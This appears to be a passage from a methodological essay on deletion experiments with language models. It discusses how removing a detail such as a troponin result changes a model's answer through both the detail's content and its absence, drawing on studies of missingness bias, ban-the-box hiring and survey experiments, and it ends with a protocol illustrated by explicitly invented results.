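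On exam-style questions with an added hint, the method raised the faithfulness score from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. An instruction to ignore the user's opinion raised it only to 0.48 for Qwen and 0.57 for Gemma.

On 100 BBQ questions the gains were smaller and the uncertainty ranges overlapped:

| Model | Faithfulness score without the wrapper | With the wrapper |
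|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.786 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.803 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.819 |

Luo and colleagues also counted hidden influences, details with a large effect on the answer that explanations rarely mentioned. The wrapper cut these from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B but did not reduce them for Qwen3.5-9B. If deleted details could have no influence, the count should have fallen much further. Luo and colleagues explain that the smaller model's explanations cite different details each time it answers, so the wrapper deletes different things on each run. Their guarantee also assumes that the second model makes no mistakes and that the explanations cite the same details before and after the deletion.

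Even under those assumptions, a deleted detail can still affect the final answer, because it may have influenced which other details the model mentioned in its first explanation. Suppose a model that prefers women is choosing between a man and a woman for a job, and one of them is older and more experienced. Its explanation mentions age only when the older applicant is the woman, so the wrapper keeps the ages only in that case, and it always deletes gender. If the model then chooses the older applicant 80% of the time when the prompt includes the ages and 50% when it doesn't, an older woman has an 80% chance of being chosen and an older man has a 50% chance. Gender has caused this difference of 30 percentage points without appearing in the final prompt or the final explanation.

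The nurse question that Luo and colleagues use as their main illustration shows a faint sign of this. GPT-3.5's explanations cited age in 72% of runs when the older candidate was the woman and in 62% when the older candidate was the man. With 100 runs each, that difference could be chance, but a real difference of this kind would carry gender through the wrapper.

Deleting an identity can also make the answer worse. GPT-4o's explanations on the drugs question never gave race or gender as a reason, so the wrapper would delete both. Matton and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-4o would then switch, in 95% of runs, from "can't answer" to accusing the person who asked about prices. It would treat a Black man and a White woman alike, and its new explanation might describe its reasons accurately, but the text still wouldn't show who was buying drugs. Luo and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, and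 they scored how well explanations matched answers, not whether the answers were right.

### When employers stopped asking

Lawmakers have applied the same reasoning to people. Many American states and cities have "ban the box" laws, named after the box applicants used to tick, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. Employers who cannot see a record at that stage cannot reject an applicant because of it. Supporters hoped this would help Black men in particular, since they are more likely to have a record.

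Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after ban-the-box laws took effect. They varied whether the young man applying had a conviction and whether his name was distinctively Black or White. Employers who asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back applicants without one. At companies that had to remove the question about records, White applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43% more afterwards.

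Agan and Starr's preferred interpretation is that employers who could no longer see an applicant's record guessed it from the applicant's race, and exaggerated the real difference in conviction rates. A rough calculation supports the claim that they exaggerated. If employers averaged over the records they could not see, and their preferences were otherwise unchanged, they would have had to assume that about 65% of the Black applicants and none of the White applicants had a conviction to widen the gap from 7% to 43%.

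Employers could learn nothing about an applicant from the missing answer, because the law had removed the question for everyone. They guessed at criminal records from the names, which were still on the form. Averaging the effect of deleting criminal records over all applicants would have hidden most of this, since the deletion helped some groups and harmed others. Black applicants with no conviction lost the one line on the form that could have corrected the employer's guess.

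## Could the shortened prompt simply be unfamiliar to the model?

A prompt with a piece cut out may look unusual, whereas a job application form with one question fewer still looks ordinary. In one of the MedQA edits, the question still asked about "this adnexal mass" after GPT-4o had deleted the scan that found it. If a model's answer changes after an edit like that, the reason may be that the text is unlike anything in its training data, not that the model inferred something from the gap.

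Machine-learning researchers call such an input out of distribution. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) explains that models tend to work well on inputs like those they trained on and much worse when conditions change. A program that has learned house prices from homes of 50 to 200 square metres will also estimate a price for one of 5 square metres, even though its data include no homes that small.

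### Black squares and crossword puzzles

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) named this problem in a study of image classifiers. To find out which part of a photograph a classifier relies on, researchers usually paint over one part at a time, often in black. Missingness bias is the distortion this painting causes.

Jain and colleagues compared two kinds of classifier by removing squares 16 pixels wide from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and needs a value for every pixel, so they blacked the squares out. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which treats each square as a separate unit, so they could leave the squares out.

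ResNet-50 classified an image of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which random squares were blacked out. ViT-S classified it as a flatworm or, at worst, a sea slug. Across all the images, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important squares first, so lost information cannot be the main cause of the changes.

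The bias also made explanations less reliable when they came from LIME, a popular method that blanks out random parts of an image many times and estimates how much each part contributes to the answer. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different fill colours, the squares it ranked highest for ResNet-50 agreed little better across colours than random choices would. Removing those squares also changed ResNet-50's answers no faster than removing squares at random. For ViT-S, LIME's choices did clearly better than random ones.

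Training ResNet-50 on images with half the squares blacked out largely fixed the problem, while the same training made little difference to ViT-S. ViT-S also did better than ResNet-50 when the researchers blacked out its squares instead of leaving them out, so its advantage did not come only from leaving them out.

Black squares resemble a crossword, so ResNet-50 was partly responding to something the edit had added. Mucsányi and colleagues make this point about any fill colour, since even plain grey is informative to a model whose task is to find grey boxes. In a prompt, "[REDACTED]" could also add information.

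Deleting text from a prompt isn't necessarily safe, even though language models are also transformers. In ViT-S, the remaining squares keep their original positions, so the image still has a gap where the others were removed. When an evaluator cuts a sentence from a vignette, the text before and after it is joined, leaving no gap.

### Removing words from text

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) studied this problem in text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models, on two tasks, one of which was judging the sentiment of film reviews. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in five ways. Each method removed the same words, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the method.

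The two best methods were blocking the model's attention to the words and replacing them with a special mask symbol. On the film reviews, cutting the words out was up to 4.7 percentage points less accurate than blocking attention. Averaging over plausible replacement words, the approach that Covert and colleagues favour in theory, was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

Hase and colleagues then trained new copies of BERT on both full and shortened texts, giving each shortened text the same correct answer as its full version. This raised accuracy on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between methods. It also changed how important words appeared to be. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, removing the most important words lowered the ordinary models' confidence by 73 points on average, but the new models' confidence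 by only 48.

The retraining rewarded models for keeping their answer when words were deleted, which would reduce the effect of a deletion even if the shortened text had been familiar all along. We therefore can't conclude that a third of the original effect was an artefact.

Hase and colleagues also argue that, for a single trained model, it is clear why the answer changed: the evaluator removed the words. A model for which the shortened text was familiar would be a different model. They therefore reject the common claim that nobody can tell whether a deletion changed the answer by removing information or by making the input strange. Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what a model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output depends heavily on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. Suppose a model learns to rate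 single words as positive or negative, and an evaluator masks the only word. The model has never learned an answer for a bare mask, yet every importance score depends on that answer.

This seems right to me as a matter of logic, and it applies to prompts as well.

 The deletion effect is real whatever produced it, and the doubt concerns only whether it shows how the model weighs evidence.

### Correcting the shift

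Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose MCal, a correction that takes little compute. They first measure how often a model chooses each answer on full inputs and on inputs with random parts removed. They define missingness bias as the KL divergence between the two sets of frequencies, with the frequencies for the incomplete inputs as the first argument.

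MCal leaves the model itself alone and adjusts its raw scores *z* for the possible answers:

$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

The table of weights *W* and the list of offsets *b* together contain only 20 numbers for a question with four options. Sridhar and colleagues choose these numbers so that the adjusted answer to a damaged input matches the model's answer to the full input as closely as possible. They fit a separate correction for each proportion of missing input, because the bias varies with how much is missing.

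They tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. For the text, they used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and replaced up to 90% of the words in each question with a placeholder. These are some of the results, averaged over the different proportions removed:

| Data | Uncorrected | Other way of removing | Model retrained | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.009 |
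| MedQA questions | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.001 |
| MedMCQA questions | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.009 |

A model would have a bias of 0.161 if it chose each of four letters equally often on full questions but chose one of them 51% of the time on damaged ones. For the two sets of exam questions, the "other way of removing" was to cut the words out. This was about as bad as the placeholder on MedQA and worse on MedMCQA.

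In exam questions, the meaning of each answer letter changes from one question to the next. No missing finding could make "B" the better diagnosis in all of them, so an overall shift towards one letter cannot be a clinical inference. The shift need not be a reaction to unfamiliar text either, because the model has to guess when most of the words are gone, and it may tend to guess one letter more than the others.

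When the answers have fixed meanings, the measure can count sound reasoning as bias. At the invented hospital, 186 of the 420 tested patients had a positive troponin result. Given the full vignettes, the ideal reader's most likely answer is "heart attack" for those 186 and "no heart attack" for the other 234. When the results are silently deleted, the reader puts every patient's risk at 0.034 and always answers "no heart attack". The missingness bias is ln(420/234), or 0.58. A reader who treated the results as unknown would put the risk at 0.429, also answer "no heart attack" every time, and get the same score.

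MCal would remove the first reader's inference. If fitted to these vignettes, it would raise every estimate from 0.034 to 186/420, or 0.443. That is close to the correct estimate of 0.429 for patients whose results an evaluator has deleted. But the vignette of an untested patient has the same text, and for that patient 0.443 is about thirteen times the correct estimate.

The correction assumes that removal is neutral, which is true of the random removals Sridhar and colleagues used to fit it. The retraining methods of Jain and colleagues and of Hase and colleagues make the same assumption, since they too remove parts at random and keep the original answer. All three therefore teach a model to disregard gaps. This suits an evaluator who wants only the content effect, but the result describes an adjusted model, not the one people use.

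### What each explanation predicts

The shortened troponin vignette is an ordinary piece of text, and plenty of real notes don't mention troponin. Unfamiliarity is a more plausible explanation when an edit leaves a placeholder, a broken reference or half a sentence. The two explanations also make different predictions about what happens when an evaluator varies the experiment:

| Variation | If the text is unfamiliar | If the model infers something from the gap |
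|---|---|---|
| Smooth the wording around the cut | The effect shrinks | The effect remains |
| Delete an equally long but irrelevant detail | The effect is similar | There is little effect |
| Give a reason for the gap, such as a lost sample | The effect remains or grows | The effect changes to fit the reason |
| Delete tests that doctors skip for different reasons | The answers drift in much the same way | The direction depends on the test |
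| Repeat the deletion on other models | The directions vary | The directions mostly agree |

A crude program that adds points for each abnormal finding fits neither column. Deleting a high troponin result lowers its total, and deleting an irrelevant detail doesn't change it, so the program would look like a model that draws inferences. The two could be told apart only if the prompt stated why the result was missing, because the program's total would be the same whether the laboratory had lost the sample or the doctor had seen no need for the test.

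According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), many programs that measure the importance of words replace each deleted word with a neutral symbol, because deletion can make the input unfamiliar. In a vignette, such a symbol would itself look odd. Smoothing the text after a deletion makes it more familiar, but also makes it look more like a genuine record of a patient whom nobody tested, which invites the inference from absence.

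### What researchers have tested on language models

Changes in wording affect language models even when no finding is missing. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina and colleagues also rewrote patients' messages in a more expressive, colloquial tone. Accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15.9 for Qwen2.5-32B, but MedGemma-27B lost no more than 3.6 points under any of the study's edits. The tone edits covered only two of the four sources of cases, so a different mix of cases may explain part of these drops. A more emotional message may also suggest a sicker patient.

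The amount of rewriting in a prompt is a poor predictor of how much a model's answers will change. In MedPerturb, Gourabathina and colleagues turned some vignettes into conversations between a doctor and a patient, then summarized those conversations. This shifted the medical students' recommendations but not the models'. Familiarity may explain this, since language models have probably seen many conversations and summaries, but these models also recommended tests for nearly everyone, which left little room for change.

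*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) deleted sentences from BoolQ prompts and compared the changes inside different models. The models largely agreed on how big a change each deletion caused (*r*² = 0.86), but much less on whether it pushed towards "yes" or "no" (*r*² = 0.20). When the deletions were single words, agreement on direction almost vanished. We would expect this if the shortened prompts were simply unfamiliar. But BoolQ passages are encyclopaedia-style texts, not patient records, and there may be no shared inference for models to draw from a missing sentence.

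Claude reacted strongly when the nearly irrelevant symptoms were deleted from the MedQA question about the blocked artery. This also fits unfamiliarity better than inference, but it is evidence from only one question.

Kobayashi and colleagues came closest to testing a stated reason for missing values, with a rule that they meant the patient was stable. The rule may have helped only by lowering risk estimates in general, and they did not test a contrary reason, such as a laboratory fault. Liao and colleagues' comparison of silent deletion with "not specified" leaves both explanations open.

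None of these experiments both deletes relevant and irrelevant findings from the same vignettes and varies the reason they are missing. Without such an experiment, an evaluator who sees an answer change after a deletion can judge how natural the edited text looks to a person, but not how familiar it is to the model. The training data would help settle the question, but for commercial models they are not public.

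## Which experiments can separate a fact's effect from the effect of its absence?

Political scientists ran into this problem before anyone ran deletion experiments on language models. In a survey experiment, researchers give people randomly chosen versions of a story and compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but people can still use the one detail that differs to guess what the story leaves out.

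### Information equivalence

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the condition that such experiments need. Let *Z* be the version of the story, and *B<sub>i</sub>* what person *i* believes about its background. The two versions are information equivalent if

$$B_i(Z=1)=B_i(Z=0)\quad\text{for every person } i$$

If two versions of a vignette differ only in the detail the researchers meant to change, a difference in answers comes from that detail. Silently deleting a troponin result breaks this condition, because it also removes the information that a doctor ordered the test.

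Dafoe and colleagues tested the condition on 3,080 Americans, who read about a country that was close to building a nuclear weapon. Some versions called it a democracy and others said it was not one. The researchers then ran placebo tests, which are questions whose answers the edit should not affect. They asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, covering ten features such as its wealth, religion and alliances. In the basic version, the two groups' answers differed on all ten. People who read "democracy" were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly Christian ally of the United States.

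Asking people to think about the situation in general terms did not reduce the differences in their background beliefs. Stating the country's trade, alliances and military strength mainly reduced differences in beliefs about those features and closely related ones. The most effective approach was to make chance decide whether the country stayed a democracy. In that version, a gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy, and the army took over if the president died. This greatly reduced most of the differences. People were less willing to attack a democracy in every version, so a failed placebo test does not prove that the main result is wrong.

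Language models fill in background details too. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) warned that editing one factor in a prompt may change others, and Gui and Toubia (2023) measured this effect in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They had GPT-4o mini play a shopper considering 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the usual. When they raised a product's price, the model also gave higher figures for the last price it had paid and for a competing product's price. Its simulated purchases first rose with the price and then fell, whereas 991 real people bought less as prices rose.

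A stated fact can lead readers to infer others. *Confounding in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2015) explains that whether these inferences matter depends on the question. They are part of the effect of *calling* a country a democracy, but they distort an estimate of the effect of its *being* one. Suppose an experiment measures how the troponin result in a vignette affects a model's answer. If a high result leads the model to infer that the ECG was probably abnormal too, that inference is part of the effect being measured. But every version of the vignette has to make clear that the test was done.

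### Replacing the result

An evaluator can preserve that knowledge by replacing the result instead of deleting it. The evaluator runs the vignette with each plausible result, takes a weighted average of the answers, and subtracts it from the answer to the original vignette. The difference estimates the content effect, assuming that the weights are right and that the model would treat an unknown result as an average of the possible ones.

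The content effect of a negative troponin result depends heavily on the weights. At the invented hospital, where 44% of results are positive, the effect is −0.352. Equal weights give −0.397. Weights from a clinic where only 5% of results are positive give −0.040, because a negative result adds little information there. Matton and colleagues define their causal concept effect with equal weights, which is reasonable for swapping two people's genders but counts a very rare laboratory result as much as a common one.

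Weights can come from the records of similar patients, doctors' estimates, or the model's own estimates of how likely each result is. Patient records are best for measuring the result's practical value. The model's estimates are better for explaining its answer, since they show how far the result moved the model from its prior expectation.

Averaging also makes sense only for beliefs. Suppose a doctor would admit a patient with a high troponin level and send home one with a normal level. Averaging those decisions would mean sending home half of the patients whose results are unknown, but the doctor should usually keep each patient until the result arrives. An evaluator using this design should therefore ask the model for the probability of a heart attack, not for a decision.

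Small clinical changes are harder to handle, and they led Matton and colleagues to avoid replacement in their medical questions. An evaluator could use values on either side of a threshold at which treatment changes, and have doctors write down beforehand which way each value should move the diagnosis. This leaves out the values in between, where a model's judgement may be most interesting. The new value must also fit the rest of the case. For example, a normal troponin level makes little sense in a vignette that later describes treatment for a heart attack.

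Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, show that averaging over replacements can help detect facts that a meeting summary leaves out. They changed one fact in the transcript, such as "nearly three quarters" to "two thirds", "one half" or "one third", and measured how much this lowered the probability a language model assigned to the same summary. The drop should be larger if the summary contains the fact.

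They tested this on 80 pairs of summaries, one with the fact and one without. With one replacement per fact, the AUROC for telling them apart was 0.713 to 0.779 across four models, and averaging over up to three replacements raised it to between 0.764 and 0.825. Part of that gain came from having started with a poor replacement. For Falcon-7B, the one model they examined more closely, the original replacement scored 0.779 and a randomly chosen one scored 0.809 on average, so using several added only 0.016, and the choice of replacement mattered more than the number. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also found that results depend on how researchers construct the changed question.

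Replacement on its own says nothing about the absence effect. For that, the evaluator needs at least one prompt without the result.

### Crossing the test with its result

The most direct design varies two things separately: whether the vignette mentions the test, and whether it gives the result. For the ideal reader at the invented hospital, the risks are:

| | Negative result given | Result not given |
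|---|---|---|
| Test mentioned | 0.077 | 0.429 |
| Test not mentioned | Impossible | 0.034 |

The difference across the top row is the content effect (−0.352), and the difference down the right column is the absence effect (+0.394). An ordinary deletion experiment compares only two opposite corners.

One cell is empty because stating a test result also reveals that there was a test. Without this fourth cell, nobody can check whether the two factors act independently, as they could in a normal crossed experiment.

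The design assumes that mentioning a test without its result conveys only that the test took place. "The result is not back yet" sounds more natural than the ambiguous "unknown", but it implies that the patient arrived recently. An evaluator can try several wordings and report how much the model's answers vary.

Adding a version stating that no test was done shows how the model interprets a prompt that doesn't mention the test. The ideal reader gives a risk of 0.034 for both versions. A model that gives a much higher risk when the test isn't mentioned than when the prompt includes "no test was done" is allowing for the possibility that a test was done.

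### Giving a reason for the gap

Gui and Toubia call a prompting strategy ambiguous if it puts two questions with different correct answers to a model in the same words. No model, however good, can get both right. The silently shortened vignette is an example, because the right answer depends on why the result is missing.

The remedy is to state the reason and compare the model's answers to different reasons. The ideal reader would answer:

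| Statement in the vignette | Risk |
|---|---|
| The laboratory lost his troponin sample. | 0.429 |
| The researchers removed the troponin line from every record, whether or not there had been a test. | 0.200 |
| The doctor saw no need for a troponin test. | 0.034 |

A model that ignored the reason would give the same answer to all three.

The wording needs care. "The study withheld his troponin result at random" implies that there was a result to withhold, so the ideal reader would answer 0.429 rather than 0.200, even though the sentence seems to make the gap uninformative.

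People also draw conclusions from lotteries. In another experiment, Dafoe and colleagues told participants that their employer gave out free childcare places by random lottery, and that they had won or lost. The two groups still formed somewhat different impressions of the company. The researchers hadn't given the odds, so winners may have assumed there were many places and losers that there were few, which could explain the difference.

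Some evidence suggests that language models can use this kind of disclosure. When Gui and Toubia told the models that the price had been drawn at random, simulated purchases came closer to those of real people for every GPT model tested, with errors falling by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error fell from 0.532 to 0.397. However, the new prompt also changed the model's role from the customer to an expert predicting a customer's behaviour, which may explain part of the improvement.

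The model may also treat the reason as false or overreact to it. Kobayashi and colleagues print a response in which a model, told to read missing tests as a sign of stability, lists the absence of three measurements as possibly protective. That shows the model following an instruction, and it might have followed the opposite one just as readily. A better test gives the reason without saying what to conclude from it. To check for overreaction, an evaluator can attach the same statement to an unrelated test, for example that the laboratory lost the patient's vitamin D sample. If the estimated risk of a heart attack changes just as much, the model is reacting to the mention of a lost sample and not to the missing troponin result.

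### Deleting something irrelevant

Deleting an irrelevant detail of similar length shows how much the model's answers change after any cut of that size. This baseline can show whether deleting the fact changes the answers more than that, but it cannot separate the content effect from the absence effect, because an irrelevant detail should have neither.

Yang and colleagues show why a paraphrase baseline is necessary. In one experiment, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answers to 14.9% of MedQA questions when they swapped the patient's gender, but it changed 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence. Rerunning the same prompt is too weak a control. In their reanalysis of MedPerturb, 14 of 24 comparisons showed more change than repeated sampling would produce, but 12 of those 14 showed no more change than a paraphrase produced.

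The control edit must also be the same size as the deletion. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of words changed by a paraphrase from 5% to 60%, the share of home-care decisions that changed rose from 6% to 14%. A deletion's effect would therefore look too small next to a longer control edit and too large next to a shorter one.

Karkehabadi and colleagues ran both kinds of control. Deleting the fact in question distinguished the summaries about as well as replacing it did, with an AUROC of 0.731 to 0.787. Deleting an unrelated passage did no better than chance (0.493 to 0.527), so the models were responding to that particular fact and not to any cut. But when the researchers subtracted the effect of paraphrases that kept the meaning, the AUROC for replacement fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, which means much of the apparent sensitivity to the fact was sensitivity to its wording. In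 one case, changing "simple" to "complex" ranked the two summaries correctly, but changing it to "straightforward" reversed the order.

Their results also suggest that replacement has no general advantage over deletion. A reader has little reason to expect any particular figure in a meeting transcript, so its absence means little. But a reader would expect a troponin result in a case of chest pain, and could draw conclusions from its absence.

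Truly irrelevant details are hard to find. Even "He came by taxi" suggests a milder illness, because patients who feel very ill tend to call an ambulance. Paraphrasing a medical case can also change its emphasis, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Either problem makes the baseline too high and can hide a real effect.

### Asking the model what it assumed

An evaluator can also show the model the shortened vignette and ask whether the man has had a troponin test and, if so, how likely it is that the result was high. The evaluator has to ask this in a separate session so that the question cannot influence the diagnosis. This check is the counterpart of a placebo test. Li and Gulotty, in *Information Exposure and Belief Manipulation in Survey Experiments*, recommend similar checks for people, measuring whether respondents took in the information and whether their beliefs changed as intended.

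The answers can be checked against the model's other estimates. If *t* is the probability the model gives to the test having been done, a consistent reader's answer after silent deletion should be

$$p_{silent}=t\,p_{unknown}+(1-t)\,p_{not\ done}$$

where *p*<sub>unknown</sub> is the answer when the text says that the test was done but gives no result. The evaluator can solve this for *t* and compare it with what the model says. At the invented hospital, a reader who answers 0.034 is treating the test as not done (*t* = 0). A reader who answers 0.200 has a *t* of 0.42, which is the share of all patients who were tested. If a model says there was a 42% chance of a test but gives a risk of 0.034, its diagnosis does not rest on the belief it reports.

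A mismatch is hard to interpret, however, because the question mentions troponin, and the model may not have considered the test until someone asked. Starting with an open question, such as which tests the man has had, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Adding details to the prompt to hold the model's beliefs constant has a similar drawback. When Gui and Toubia told their simulated shoppers the price of a competing drink, the shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never otherwise. Stating the price stopped the model from guessing it, but also made the model choose on price alone, which real shoppers don't do.

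### Reporting a range

An evaluator who has only the full and shortened prompts, as when reanalysing a published study, must assume a value for the absence effect to estimate the content effect. If the deletion effect is Δ and the assumed absence effect is δ, the content effect is Δ − δ. For the negative troponin result, Δ is +0.042, so the content effect is +0.042 if the absence had no effect, zero if δ is also 0.042, and −0.352 if δ is 0.394. Reporting the value of δ at which the sign changes lets readers judge whether the absence effect is more likely to be above or below it.

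An extra prompt that replaces the negative result with a positive one narrows the range. If it gives a risk of 0.871, a consistent reader's answer to "test done, result unknown" must lie between 0.077 and 0.871, because it is a weighted average of the answers to the two results. The content effect of the negative result must then lie between −0.794 and zero, and the absence effect between +0.042 and +0.836. Even without knowing the weights, we can tell that this reader inferred something from the omission, because its answer to the silent prompt, 0.034, is lower than its answer to either result.

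These limits hold only if the reader is consistent, and a real model may not be. Dafoe and colleagues advise survey researchers to reason through the likely direction and size of any remaining bias. A model's answers to the separate questions about testing can help set plausible limits here.

### A protocol for one vignette

The designs work best together, as in this case: "A 58-year-old man has had chest pain for two hours. His pulse is 96. His jacket is green. His troponin is high. What is the probability that he is having a heart attack?" The prompt mentions the jacket so that the evaluator can delete a sentence of the same length as the one about troponin.

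Before running anything, the evaluator decides what to measure and how large a difference counts. Here the measure is the effect of the high result on the model's estimate, compared with knowing only that the test was done. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) treats an edit as having an effect if it changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change is at most 15. It leaves out changes in between. A single vignette with many runs can use lower thresholds, such as 10 and 5 points.

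The evaluator then writes the versions by hand and asks a colleague to check that each changes only what it should. The model answers each version 100 times in separate sessions. If its estimates vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two versions has a margin of error of about 4 points. These results are invented:

| Version | Text about troponin | Average estimate |
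|---|---|---|
| Original | His troponin is high. | 70% |
| Replacement | His troponin is normal. | 15% |
| Result pending | He has had a troponin test, but the result is not back yet. | 45% |
| No test | He has not had a troponin test. | 25% |
| Line removed | The researchers removed the troponin line from every record, whether or not there had been a test. | 37% |
| Silent deletion | None | 30% |
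| Jacket deleted | His troponin is high. | 69% |

In separate sessions, the model estimates a 40% chance that the man has had a troponin test when given the silently shortened version, and a 55% chance of a high result when given the pending version.

The deletion effect is 70 − 30 = +40 points. It splits into a content effect of 70 − 45 = +25 and an absence effect of 45 − 30 = +15. Deleting the jacket changed the estimate by only 1 point, so a general reaction to deleted text cannot explain either effect.

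The evaluator can check this interpretation against the model's other answers. Weighting its estimates for high and normal results by its own expectations gives 0.55 × 70 + 0.45 × 15 = 45%, the same as its answer to the pending version. Its stated belief about testing implies an estimate of 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 25 = 33% after silent deletion, close to the 30% it actually gave. If these figures had disagreed badly, the evaluator would have reason to doubt that the model interpreted "not back yet" as intended.

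A report of the experiment should give the full text of every version and say who wrote and checked them. It should name the exact model version, the settings, the dates and the number of runs, because, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns, an unannounced update can leave researchers comparing two different models. It should give each difference with its sign and margin of error, including the differences for the controls, and say where any weights came from. For the invented results, the main finding might read:

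Stating that troponin was high raised the model's estimate by 40 points compared with leaving it out. Of this, 25 points came from the result itself and 15 from what the model concluded when the vignette did not mention a test. We calculated this split by comparing both versions with a third, in which the result was "not back yet". If we instead tell the model in the third version that we removed the line from every record, the split is 33 and 7.
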